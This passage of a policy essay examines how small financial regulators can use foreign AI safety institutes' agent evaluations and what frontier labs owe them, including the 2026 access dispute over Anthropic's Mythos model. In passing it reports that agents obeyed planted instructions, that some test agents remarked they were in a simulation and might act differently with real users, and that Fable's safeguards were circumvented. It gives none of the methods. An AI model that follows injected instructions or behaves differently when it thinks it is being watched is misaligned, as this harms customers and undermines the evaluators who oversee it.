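Tools and permissions differ in almost every deployment. The joint exercise used a simple agent with few safeguards to expose basic problems. The bank's agent could be safer than that one, because the bank's payment system rejects large refunds, or more dangerous, because the agent can change customers' account details. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends reproducing the live system's tools, filters and memory as faithfully as possible. Otherwise testers may miss the form a general weakness takes in a particular deployment. For example, a model that invents historical facts in a laboratory might invent a refund policy at the bank. Some agents in the joint exercise also remarked that they were in a simulation, so they may behave differently with real customers.

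The evidence on language is mixed. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages, but South Korea's institute compared the same tasks in English and Korean and found that 50 cases passed only in English and nine only in Korean. The smaller model answered in Kiswahili 74% of the time and often switched to English. In the February 2025 exercise, according to Adan and colleagues, Kiswahili results differed by up to 31 percentage points between the two chat models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that Kenya's contributors also saw misread prompts and answers that mixed Kiswahili with English.

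Automated judges can also miss differences in tone between languages. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge treated the English "they're still learning" as similar to a Swahili phrase meaning "it is just childishness", which a native speaker found harsher. Overall, that judge agreed with the native speaker 95% of the time, far more often than the judges in the joint exercise agreed with people. But it only had to compare short texts, which is probably easier than judging a chain of actions.

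The mix of users can change a score without any change in the agent. Malicious users accounted for 93 of the 156 tasks in the joint exercise, while most bank customers are honest. Suppose that 2% of the bank's requests are malicious, 3% contain planted instructions and 95% are innocent but risky. The larger model's pass rate in Kiswahili would then be

0.02 × 33% + 0.03 × 79% + 0.95 × 72% ≈ 71%,

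compared with 51% in the exercise. Most real requests would be more straightforward than these, so the bank might do better still. But thieves can send thousands of messages once they find a weakness, and the share of malicious requests would not stay at 2%.

The joint exercise covered fraud and leaks, so it would not have revealed an agent that wrongly froze a trader's account or delayed refunds for weeks. The regulator should list the harms it worries about most and mark which ones the foreign testers looked for.

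A regulator can rely more on a foreign evaluation's bad results than on its good ones. If a model obeys planted instructions in a simple English test, the regulator can reasonably assume that it will also do so in Kiswahili until the bank demonstrates a control that prevents it. A model that resists them in English may still obey them in Kiswahili, so the regulator still needs evidence from the bank.

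### Errors over 20 steps

Small differences between languages can become large ones over a long task. Suppose a refund takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the next. An agent that gets 98% of steps right completes the whole task with probability

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

In a less-tested language, the agent might get 95% of steps right, which gives

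0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Out of 1,000 refunds, the agent would complete about 668 in the first case and 358 in the second.

| Steps in the task | Tasks completed at 98% a step | Tasks completed at 95% a step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% |
| 5 | 90% | 77% |
| 10 | 82% | 60% |
| 20 | 67% | 36% |
| 40 | 45% | 13% |

The two rates are illustrations, since the joint exercise scored whole tasks, not single steps. They show why a foreign test of short tasks can be misleading. An agent would have to get about 99.7% of steps right to complete 95% of 20-step tasks.

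The assumption of independent steps is often wrong. An agent that misunderstands a customer's dialect may get most of one conversation wrong and none of the next. If all the errors fell in the same few conversations, an agent with the same 95% average would complete 95% of tasks. The real completion rate is probably between 36% and 95%.

Agents can also recover from mistakes. If the agent or an employee catches and repairs four out of five errors, the effective success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, and the agent completes 82% of tasks. An incomplete refund may also do little harm if the agent stops and passes the case to a person.

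The regulator should therefore ask for results on whole tasks about as long as the bank's own. The bank can also reduce the number of steps the agent takes unchecked by having an employee review the work after every five. If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it will reach each check without an error 77% of the time, and the employee can correct any errors before money moves.

### What medicines regulators do

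Medicines regulators have relied on each other for much longer. The World Health Organization's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) allows an authority to give significant weight to another authority's assessment, as long as it remains responsible for its own decision and the product is essentially the same as the one the other authority assessed. The WHO can also share its full reports on medicines it has assessed with national regulators if the manufacturer agrees, and the regulators then aim to decide within 90 days.

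Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia went further in 2013 with ZaZiBoNa, a scheme for joint reviews of medicines that other southern African countries later joined. One country's regulator writes the first assessment of a medicine, and another checks it. Assessors from all the member countries then meet to agree on questions for the manufacturer and a recommendation, but each country still makes its own decision.

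When banks in several countries use the same vendor's agent, their financial regulators could share one review, with one regulator writing it and a second checking it.

The comparison with medicines has several limits. A manufacturer normally needs a regulator's approval before making an important change to a medicine, while an AI provider can replace a model overnight. A medicine also works in much the same way in Lusaka as in London, and regulators know many of the exceptions. For example, they ask for evidence that a medicine survives local heat and humidity. No one has a comparable list of the local conditions that change how an agent behaves.

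Britain's AI institute also has less legal power than a medicines regulator. A manufacturer has to submit its trial data and get the regulator's approval before it can sell a medicine. The institute cannot demand access to a model and does not license models, so its findings are closer to a published study than to an approval. A small regulator can reasonably use a safety institute's methods and act on its warnings, but it has no foreign approval to rely on.

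### The "Open Veins" charge

Many AI systems in use never reach a safety institute. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) looked for published independent audits and assessments of AI systems used in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and South and South-East Asia. They found fewer than 20 from the past decade, and perhaps 10 to 15 on the strictest definition. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. They found no fully published audit for sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean.

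The paper's best evidence comes from an audit that the client never released. In 2019 and 2020 the authors' organisation, Eticas, examined a Latin American government's system for predicting which children were at risk. The system scored 3.9 million children every month. Its developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked children by risk, which sounds excellent. But what it predicted was whether the authorities would separate a child from their family, which happened to about three children in 1,000, and it flagged the top 5% of scores. At that threshold it detected 73% of the cases. For every 10,000 children, that means:

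| | Separated from family | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 | 478 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 9,492 | 9,500 |
| Total | 30 | 9,970 | 10,000 |

A caseworker who trusted the 0.94 figure might ignore the eight children the system missed. The system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, whom its developers had left out of the training data. No test of a general-purpose model abroad would have revealed either problem, but an official with the outcome records and a spreadsheet could have found the first.

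Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the safety institutes have "no tools for AI's present". They say the institutes look only at the most advanced models and at dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to the paper, no institute has a mandate to monitor systems after deployment or measure how those systems affect the people they score and serve.

Eticas has a commercial arm that sells audits, so it would benefit if more organisations had to buy them. Most of the systems in the paper produce scores or advice and are not agents. The paper also wrongly gives the network eleven members instead of ten, and treats the International AI Safety Report, which a separate panel of experts wrote, as the network's first report. None of this undermines the main finding. Even if the search missed two thirds of the audits, the total would be 60 in ten years, which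 is very few for most of the world's population.

The institutes' mandate is the closest thing they have to a reply. The network sees its job as improving the science of measurement so that companies, governments and outside testers can evaluate AI themselves. On this view, local auditors and regulators are responsible for checking a benefits system in Bogotá, using methods the institutes have developed.

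Singapore has gone beyond this. Its institute calls monitoring after deployment essential, and AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that paired 17 organisations that use AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The joint exercise on fraud and leaks also covered more ordinary harms than the paper's list suggests. The charge is therefore too broad, but it applies to most of the network. The institutes' division of labour works only if someone in each country does the local testing, and in most of these countries nobody has the money or the duty to do it.

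Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and charities to fill this gap by making independent evaluation a condition of their funding. They have some evidence that modest checks are worthwhile. Eticas carried out 13 short assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region and found that every system had problems its developers could fix. For example, a service that gives farming advice in Kenya and India had no structured defences against planted instructions. A small regulator could start with short reviews of local systems and turn to foreign institutes for the tests it cannot run.

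### What the institutes owe

Safety institutes answer to their own governments, so their duties to foreign regulators are moral and political, not legal. The case for such duties is strongest where an institute has used another country's labour. Kenyan staff wrote tasks and labelled results for the joint exercise, and Kenya should at least be able to reuse what its staff helped to build. Governments that want other countries to buy their companies' models also have an interest in helping those countries check the models.

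Five duties seem reasonable. The costs are rough estimates.

| Duty | What it would involve | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Usable methods | A short set of tasks and a scoring sheet that ordinary inspectors can follow | Low |
| Results by language | Separate scores, with the rate at which native speakers disagreed with the automated judge | Medium |
| A contact for questions | A named person who replies within ten working days | Low |
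| Tests on request | A few tests a year for regulators that cannot run them | High |
| Seats in setting priorities | Influence over which harms, languages and tasks come first | Low in money, high in negotiation |

The institutes already share some methods. Britain's testing software, Inspect, is free, but a regulator without an engineer would struggle to use it. A spreadsheet of 30 tasks would be more useful to that regulator, even though it would be less powerful.

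Money limits what the institutes can do. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put their average budget at $10 million and their staff at a few dozen. Suppose an institute has 40 employees, and each request for a test takes two of them three weeks. Ten requests a year would take 60 working weeks, or about 3% of the institute's staff time. A hundred would take about 30%, which is too much, so the institute would have to ration them. A fair way to do this is to follow advice from France's institute, summarized by UK AISI, that evaluators should know before testing which decision the result will inform and which results would change it. Requests from several regulators about the same agent should go to the front of the queue.

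Some useful testing can be done on a small budget. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects. In one, the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI needed only about 20 hours on high-end processors to study speech recognition. But none of the projects had standing infrastructure with its own computing power, a permanent team and funding for several years. A modest five-year grant might help a regional laboratory more than an invitation to another joint exercise.

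Secrecy is sometimes justified. Canada's institute recommends being open about a test's purpose and methods while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. Publishing all the questions can also ruin a test, because developers may then train models on them. Neither is a reason to keep a bank supervisor from learning which model failed a fraud test. If the institutes don't want to publish the name, they could give it to regulators in confidence.

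National mandates are the hardest obstacle. In September 2026 the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute until American agencies had reviewed them, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Britain regained access after 17 days. A small regulator that depended on British results would also have had to wait, with no power to change the situation.

Institutes sometimes make commitments to each other. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits the two countries to sharing information on the risks of advanced AI and to exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Kenya could ask for similar terms, and a group of African or Latin American regulators could ask for a more limited agreement.

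Giving countries a say in priorities would cost little money, but members would have to give up some control. Adan and colleagues propose that each participant in a joint test should lead at least one group of harms or tasks, including its scoring. Participants should also get direct access to the models, written multi-year terms, automated judges checked in their own language, and the right to publish separately and reuse the materials. Judging by the public record, Kenya's part in the agent exercise did not fully meet any of these conditions.

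The institutes can take on the first three duties in the table now because these require few resources. They will have to keep tests on request to a small number, and the first seats should go to countries that contribute staff and language skills.

### Using a foreign report

An official can go through the following questions in an afternoon by comparing the foreign report with the bank's answers about its agent.

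| Question | If the answer is no or unknown |
|---|---|
| Does the report name the exact model version that the bank uses? | Ask the institute or supplier, and treat the result as background until they answer |
| Is it clear what a "pass" means? | Do not quote the score in a decision |
| Could the tested agent reach and change similar things? | Compare the permissions and test any extra ones locally |
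| Did the testers use the customers' language, and did native speakers check the scoring? | Have two native speakers score a sample of the bank's own cases |
| Were the tasks as long as the bank's? | Ask for results on whole tasks, or add a human check partway through |
| Did the test include honest customers as well as attackers? | Use the separate results for each group, not the overall score |
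| Did it cover the most serious local harms? | List the missing ones and ask the bank for evidence on each |
| Were there enough tasks and repeated runs to trust the result? | Ignore small differences between models or languages |
| Is the tester independent of the provider and the supplier? | Look for a second source |
| Has nothing important changed since the test? | Ask for new results, or have the bank rerun its own tests |

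The official should then record in a one-page note which findings the regulator relied on, which it set aside and why. The note should expire when the bank changes the model, tools or language.

Nobody outside the network can tell which models the joint exercise covered, so the Kenyan bank's regulator could not rely on it as a test of the bank's agent. The regulator could still use the findings as a warning about planted instructions and about automated scoring in Kiswahili. It might allow the agent to draft refunds for employees to approve. The agent could pay small refunds without approval only after passing a test on the bank's own Kiswahili cases, similar to the acceptance test for a public buyer.

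## What frontier labs owe in information and access

Safety institutes test only some models and do not always say which. A regulator with further questions has to ask the frontier lab, the company that developed the model. The lab knows its own test results and the incidents it has discovered. Within limits set by its government, it also decides who may use its most dangerous models. In 2026 India spent more than six months seeking access to one such model.

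### The dispute over Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws and ways to exploit them. ThePrint's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that it found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Anthropic considered a public release too dangerous. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 named partners, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair widely used software before attackers had similar tools. Mythos is a restricted model, which means that a lab offers it only to selected users because of its dangerous capabilities or a government order.

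The named partners included no Indian bank, company or public agency, although India's instant-payment system handles over 18 billion transactions a month. By 17 April, the payment companies One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs had asked for early access, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the industry association Nasscom asked to join Glasswing and that Indian officials negotiated with both Washington and Anthropic. Richer countries were also worried, and PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing* describes European officials urging their American counterparts to share what they knew.

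On 2 June Anthropic opened the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. Anthropic also promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) to extend the programme's geographical reach much further. Asia Insurance Post reports that fewer than ten Indian organisations, from both government and the private sector, had access. Officials did not name them. According to *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors*, officials said that CERT-In could be among the public bodies to receive a preview.

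Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. The models were Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, a public model with similar abilities, plus safeguards against dangerous cyber work. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. It said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but it understood that someone had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. In the company's view, the technique revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

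Whatever the legal cause, a bank that ran an agent on Fable 5 had an outage at 10:21 on a Friday night, Lagos time. Anthropic's other models kept working, so the bank could have switched to one of them if it had already tested it as a substitute. Without a substitute, its employees would have had to process refunds by hand.

Access returned in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos |
|---|---|---|
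| 12 June | Nobody | Mythos 5 off for everyone |
| 26 June | Nobody | Around 100 US organisations |
| 1 July | All customers | Approved Glasswing members |
| 21 August | All customers | Also business customers, through a tool that returns only findings |
| 6 October | All customers | Also security workers who pass Anthropic's checks |
| 3 November | All customers | Officials say that CERT-In has access |

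The Commerce Department's letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) describes these partners as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The department dropped its licence requirement on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

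Accounts differ on whether Mythos 5 was still restricted. Anthropic said the department had lifted the controls on both models. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, reported that Washington had kept the restrictions on Mythos 5 and that only the original Glasswing members could use it. If so, the Indian organisations that joined in June had lost access. Either way, most Indian agencies still had no access, because Anthropic was working with the US government on any expansion beyond approved members, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*.

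India had meanwhile begun testing critical software with other models. IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) describes a "war room" at CERT-In. Gupta reports that S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top official, said the substitutes were 60–70% as capable as Mythos. In Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), however, Krishnan's figure is the share of the testing that existing models can do. If the figure is a share of the testing, officials know which tests remain, but if it measures capability, the substitutes may miss the most difficult flaws in every system, and nobody will know which ones. Krishnan also encouraged departments to spend at least 15% of their IT budgets on cybersecurity, which would help against attackers using any model.

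On 3 November, 210 days after the first announcement, IT ministry sources said that CERT-In had access to Mythos and would start slowly, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes them but does not give the terms of access, so it is unclear which programme CERT-In joined, whose systems it may test and whether the US government had to agree.

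It is harder to establish whether African or Latin American authorities made similar requests, because the press coverage concentrated on India. Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* names India and 13 other countries in the June expansion, none of them in Africa or Latin America. The list is incomplete, since Anthropic spoke of more than 15 countries.

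An agency in Nairobi or Lima can now apply directly for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access and does not list eligible countries. The lowest level, for defensive work, requires identity checks and basic login security, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A government team that wants to simulate attacks must name its leader, prove its experience, have its staff pass background checks, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test. For the highest level, which covers systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

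Approval covers only the applicant's own systems by default. A central bank that wanted to scan commercial banks' software would probably need separate permission, as a security firm does to scan its clients' systems. Members must also let Anthropic retain data for monitoring unless they have an exemption, so a regulator should check whether bank secrecy law allows it to send a bank's code abroad.

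### Five things a regulator may want

"Access" can mean anything from a web page to a model that finds ways into power stations. The ratings below are rough estimates.

| Item | Purpose | Cost to the lab | Security risk | Staff the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documentation | Check what a deployer claims about its model | Low | Very low | An official who can follow a technical summary |
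| Notice of incidents | Warn affected organisations and other users of the model | Low per notice; searching records costs more | Low to medium | Someone who reads the mailbox every day |
| Named contact | Ask about an update or reach the lab in an emergency | About one employee for all small regulators | Very low | One official |
| Confidential test results | Decide what to test locally | Medium | Medium | A specialist, possibly shared |
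| Use of a restricted model | Find flaws in national systems before attackers do | High | High | A security team, and engineers to install repairs |

Public documentation should list model versions, retirement dates, the languages the lab tested in, known weaknesses and what changed in each update. If a Kenyan bank says its model resists instructions hidden in documents, an official could then see that the lab had tested this only in English. Small agencies do use such material. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) summarized the changes four days after Anthropic widened access to Mythos in August.

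Labs should notify regulators when a model is withdrawn, as well as when there is an intrusion. On 12 June, a central bank would have wanted to know within the hour that two models had gone offline, so that it could ask its banks which of their agents had stopped.

A named contact for regulators would cost a lab very little. If 150 small regulators each sent four questions a year, and each answer took three hours, the work would total 1,800 hours, slightly more than one full-time job. For comparison, Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, puts Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion.

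Confidential test results are useful to a regulator when they change what it does next. Suppose a lab reports that its model followed hidden instructions in 2% of English tests and 9% of Swahili ones. The regulator could require human approval for payments triggered by a Swahili document and focus its own testing on Swahili. Someone still has to judge whether the lab's tests were sound. A few regulators could share a specialist to review the results, if the confidentiality agreement allows it.

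A restricted model requires far more staff. The first 50 or so Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the early weeks, or about 200 each. If an agency found 200 flaws and one specialist spent eight hours confirming each, the confirmation alone would take a year. A small agency would find fewer, because most of the partners have much more code. But Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and repairing flaws.

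Mythos would also be little help with most of a bank supervisor's questions about agents. It can find a vulnerability in the payment software, but it cannot determine whether the refund agent treats customers fairly or whether employees read what they approve.

### Why labs might owe anything

Labs don't have a duty to help every government that asks. The argument that they owe foreign regulators something relies on three premises: labs put people abroad at risk, they earn money there, and only they have the information.

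The first premise is the strongest. The labs themselves told CERT-In that models under test had entered the systems of Indian organisations that had never agreed to take part. Someone who creates a danger for others should warn them, just as a dam's owner should warn villages downstream, including those across a border. The premise is weaker when a bank chooses to use an agent, because the bank then shares responsibility for the risk.

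Mythos has mixed effects on security outside the Glasswing programme. Glasswing members repaired software that Indian banks also use, which protected some people outside the programme. But a published repair also helps attackers work out where the flaw was. ThePrint cites an estimate from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, that the average time from disclosure of a flaw to its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than a day in 2026. A bank that takes a month to install repairs could be worse off than before.

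The profit premise supports the duty less well. India accounted for 5.8% of Anthropic's customers in 2025, according to Lakshmi T, and is the company's second-largest market by consumption, according to industry estimates in Gupta's article. A company that sells in a country can reasonably expect to follow its rules. But customers already get a service for their money, and although profit helps explain how the company can afford to give their government test results, it does not by itself explain why the company has a duty to do so. The premise also gives no claim to a country where the lab has hardly any customers, even if its models can reach computers there.

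A regulator should ask a lab only for information it cannot get elsewhere. Only the lab can search its internal test records for intrusions, but outsiders can test a model's behaviour. Anthropic says that the UK's AI Security Institute, the US government and private organisations all tested Fable's safeguards before its release. The regulator can get the access settings and the action log from the deployer.

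Together, these premises support a duty to share information about a danger, but not a duty to hand over the model. The dam's owner owes the villages a warning, not control of the dam. A claim to the model needs a further premise, that people abroad cannot protect themselves without it. India's experience only partly supports that premise, because India did much of the work with substitute models and needed no special model for urgent repairs. In April CERT-In had already told organisations to install critical repairs within 24 hours.

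### Objections to a duty

**Misuse and leaks.** Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users got into Mythos through an outside vendor on the day Anthropic announced it, according to ThePrint. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of an effect on its own systems beyond the vendor's. Each new organisation with access adds to this risk. If every organisation has a 1% chance of a leak in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among 50 is

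1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%,

and among 200 it is about 87%. The 1% is invented, but even careful organisations add up.

A partial reply is to share the model's results without giving access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tool that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The user cannot ask the model to write an attack. A leaked list of unrepaired flaws would still endanger one organisation's systems, but a leaked model would endanger everyone's. The objection barely applies to providing a contact or a public document, and a lab can leave attack methods out of its incident notices.

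**Export law.** A lab cannot owe regulators anything its own government forbids it to provide. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so the problem affects more than one company. But the June order, as Anthropic described it, concerned access to two models, and would not have prevented the company from answering a regulator's email or reporting an intrusion. A future order could go further, so any agreement with a lab should require the lab at least to tell regulators when the law stops it from keeping a promise.

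**Trade secrets.** Labs have a fair case for protecting training methods and unreleased products. A bank supervisor can do without both, since it needs to know how often a model fails at a task, and failure rates reveal little about how to build a model. Detailed test results may reveal more, but financial regulators already hold confidential information from banks and can offer labs similar protection, unless a freedom of information law prevents it.

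Requests for information burden small developers more than large labs. Suppose 150 regulators each send a different questionnaire every year, and each takes 20 hours to answer. A large lab would barely notice the total of 3,000 hours, but it would take up 6% of the working time of a company with 30 employees. A single common form that took 100 hours would reduce this to 0.2%. Regulators could also exempt small developers from everything except incident notices. A complaint that is harder to answer is that cooperative labs do the work while their rivals ignore the same request. The best answer is to require every provider that sells to banks to comply with the request as a condition of selling to them.

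Some governments might abuse the access labs give them. A security service could use a restricted model to break into journalists' phones, or keep the flaws it finds for its own spying. An incident notice could also reveal to the government that an opposition newspaper has weak security. Labs can reduce the risk from incident notices by telling the affected organisation first and giving the regulator only what it needs to warn others.

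The first danger is much harder to remove, and it isn't confined to poorer or less democratic countries. According to Lakshmi T, Anthropic's conflict with the US government in February 2026 began with a disagreement over whether Claude could be used for surveillance or weapons. Anthropic can monitor use and withdraw access, but then a private company is deciding which governments to trust. The company would make fewer such decisions if it gave access to an independent emergency response team, or only to scan results.

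| Item | Misuse and leaks | Export law | Trade secrets | Unequal burdens | Abuse by governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documentation | Weak | Weak | Leave out design details | Use a common form | Weak |
| Notice of incidents | Leave out attack methods | Weak | Weak | Use a common form | Tell the affected organisation first |
| Named contact | Weak | Weak | Weak | Share one contact across countries | Weak |
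| Confidential test results | Limit who reads them | Depends on the content | Sign an agreement | Send everyone the same summary | Leave out ways around safeguards |
| Use of a restricted model | Strong | Sometimes decisive | Weak | Strong | Strong |

No objection overrides a frontier lab's duty to provide public documentation, incident notices and a named contact. A lab owes a regulator confidential results only if the regulator can keep them secret and has someone to read them, so the lab could reasonably refuse some requests. Labs have no general duty to let regulators use a restricted model.

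A lab that restricts a model still has a narrower duty to treat applicants fairly. It should publish its criteria, decide by a stated date, explain refusals and offer scan results where it cannot offer the model. Anthropic now does some of this through its verification programme. It publishes its requirements, sets target dates for the two lower levels and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. In April, India had no comparable programme through which to apply for Mythos.

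### What the Paris Call promises

Labs and governments made some related promises on 9 November 2026, when French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on the safety of advanced AI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies and six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) as the first signatories. The Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer includes the Japanese company Sakana AI.

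Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Sierra Leone is the only African country on the Dutch list, which includes neither India nor any Latin American country.

The Call is a diplomatic statement and creates no legal duty by itself. It has no deadlines and no penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth. Its wording is also much firmer on some of the five items than on others:

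| Item | What the signatories promised | What a country outside gains |
|---|---|---|
| Public documentation | Developers "commit to disclose" capabilities, limitations and known risks | It can read whatever they publish |
| Notice of incidents | They "recognize the value" of better reporting and will explore a mechanism | Nothing definite |
| Named contact | Nothing | Nothing |
| Test results | They will publish "non-sensitive findings" in a standard format | Use of a public repository |
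| Use of a restricted model | Nothing | Nothing |

The repository could be the most useful part for a small regulator, because anyone will be able to use it. It may include risk assessments and stress test results. The signatories also want the international network of safety institutes to make results more accessible to countries in different regions. But they have not said when the repository will open, and each lab can decide that an embarrassing result is too sensitive to publish.

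The signatories also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognize, and they did not limit this promise to authorities in signatory countries. A Ghanaian regulator could therefore cite it to a lab that ignored its rules on agents. The lab might reply that it meant only large regulators, and no court would settle the dispute, but a public refusal would be awkward so soon after signing.

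Signing gives a country little more than this on paper. Sierra Leone has a stronger political claim than Ghana to take part in designing the reporting mechanism, but the labs have not promised to send it any notices. The statement is open to new endorsements, according to the Canadian page, so joining would take little effort. A government that joins should write to every company on the list the same week, asking for a contact and for notice of incidents in its territory, to learn how much practical effect the signatures have.

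By contrast, the White House's demand for incident reports has no foreign signatories, but it comes from a government that can hurt the companies concerned.

### What gives a small country leverage

India waited until November for access, despite its large market, senior ministers and direct talks in Washington. CERT-In's access followed a general expansion of the programme in October, so it is hard to know how much India's pressure helped. A country with a hundredth of India's customers is unlikely to get a better result by asking alone.

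Several small countries asking together would matter more. If 15 countries each accounted for 0.3% of a lab's customers, their combined share would be 4.5%, close to India's 5.8%. Their central banks could send one letter:

> We supervise banks in 15 countries. We ask every provider whose models run our banks' agents to agree by 1 July 2027 to name a contact, report any incident affecting our banks within 24 hours of finding it, and tell us immediately if it withdraws a model. We will publish the names of the providers that agree and will expect banks to explain why they use any other provider.

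The objections above don't rule out any of the letter's requests, so a lab would struggle to find a principled reason to refuse them. Publishing the names puts pressure on providers without cutting off any bank's service. A stricter group could later forbid new contracts with providers that refuse, but this would work only if the banks had other providers to choose from.

The June shutdown led some customers to switch to other models. Lakshmi T reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. Experts told Gupta that businesses that switch are unlikely to return quickly, because they would have to repeat their tests and certification. Labs therefore have a commercial reason to avoid another sudden withdrawal, or at least to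 give as much warning as the law allows.

Switching has risks too. A cheaper open model may be worse at resisting hidden instructions, and a bank that runs it on its own computers has no provider watching for misuse. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of AI&Beyond, warned in Gupta's article that the US government might see a widespread move to Chinese models as a political signal. A regulator should want its banks to have tested a substitute, which gives them a credible alternative even if they never use it.

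Indian commentators mostly want India to get higher priority for model access. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should ask for "allied-tier treatment" or at least a transparent framework for trusted partners. The Indian think tank ORF has proposed a "Trusted AI Corridor" between India and the United States, with agreed security conditions for access, according to TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026). A system based on alliances might suit India, but it would probably give Zambia or Bolivia the lowest priority. These countries should prefer rules based on what an applicant can prove about its security. Takshashila Institution (2026) quotes a similar suggestion from Sridhar Krishna, who wanted Anthropic to offer tiers of access to users with verified identities.

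Software suppliers offer another route that does not depend on Washington or on the size of the market. Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reported that in May Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were testing their software for weaknesses that Mythos could exploit. Infosys was looking to repair Finacle, its widely used banking software. Every bank that installs the repair will benefit, whether or not its regulator has seen Mythos. Many of the organisations that joined Glasswing in June also maintain software that others rely on.

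A small regulator can ask each bank who supplies its core software, whether the supplier has scanned that software with an advanced model, and how quickly the bank installs patches. The bank can answer the last question from its own records. If patches take 40 days on average to install, a regulator that wants fewer successful attacks should start by shortening that delay.
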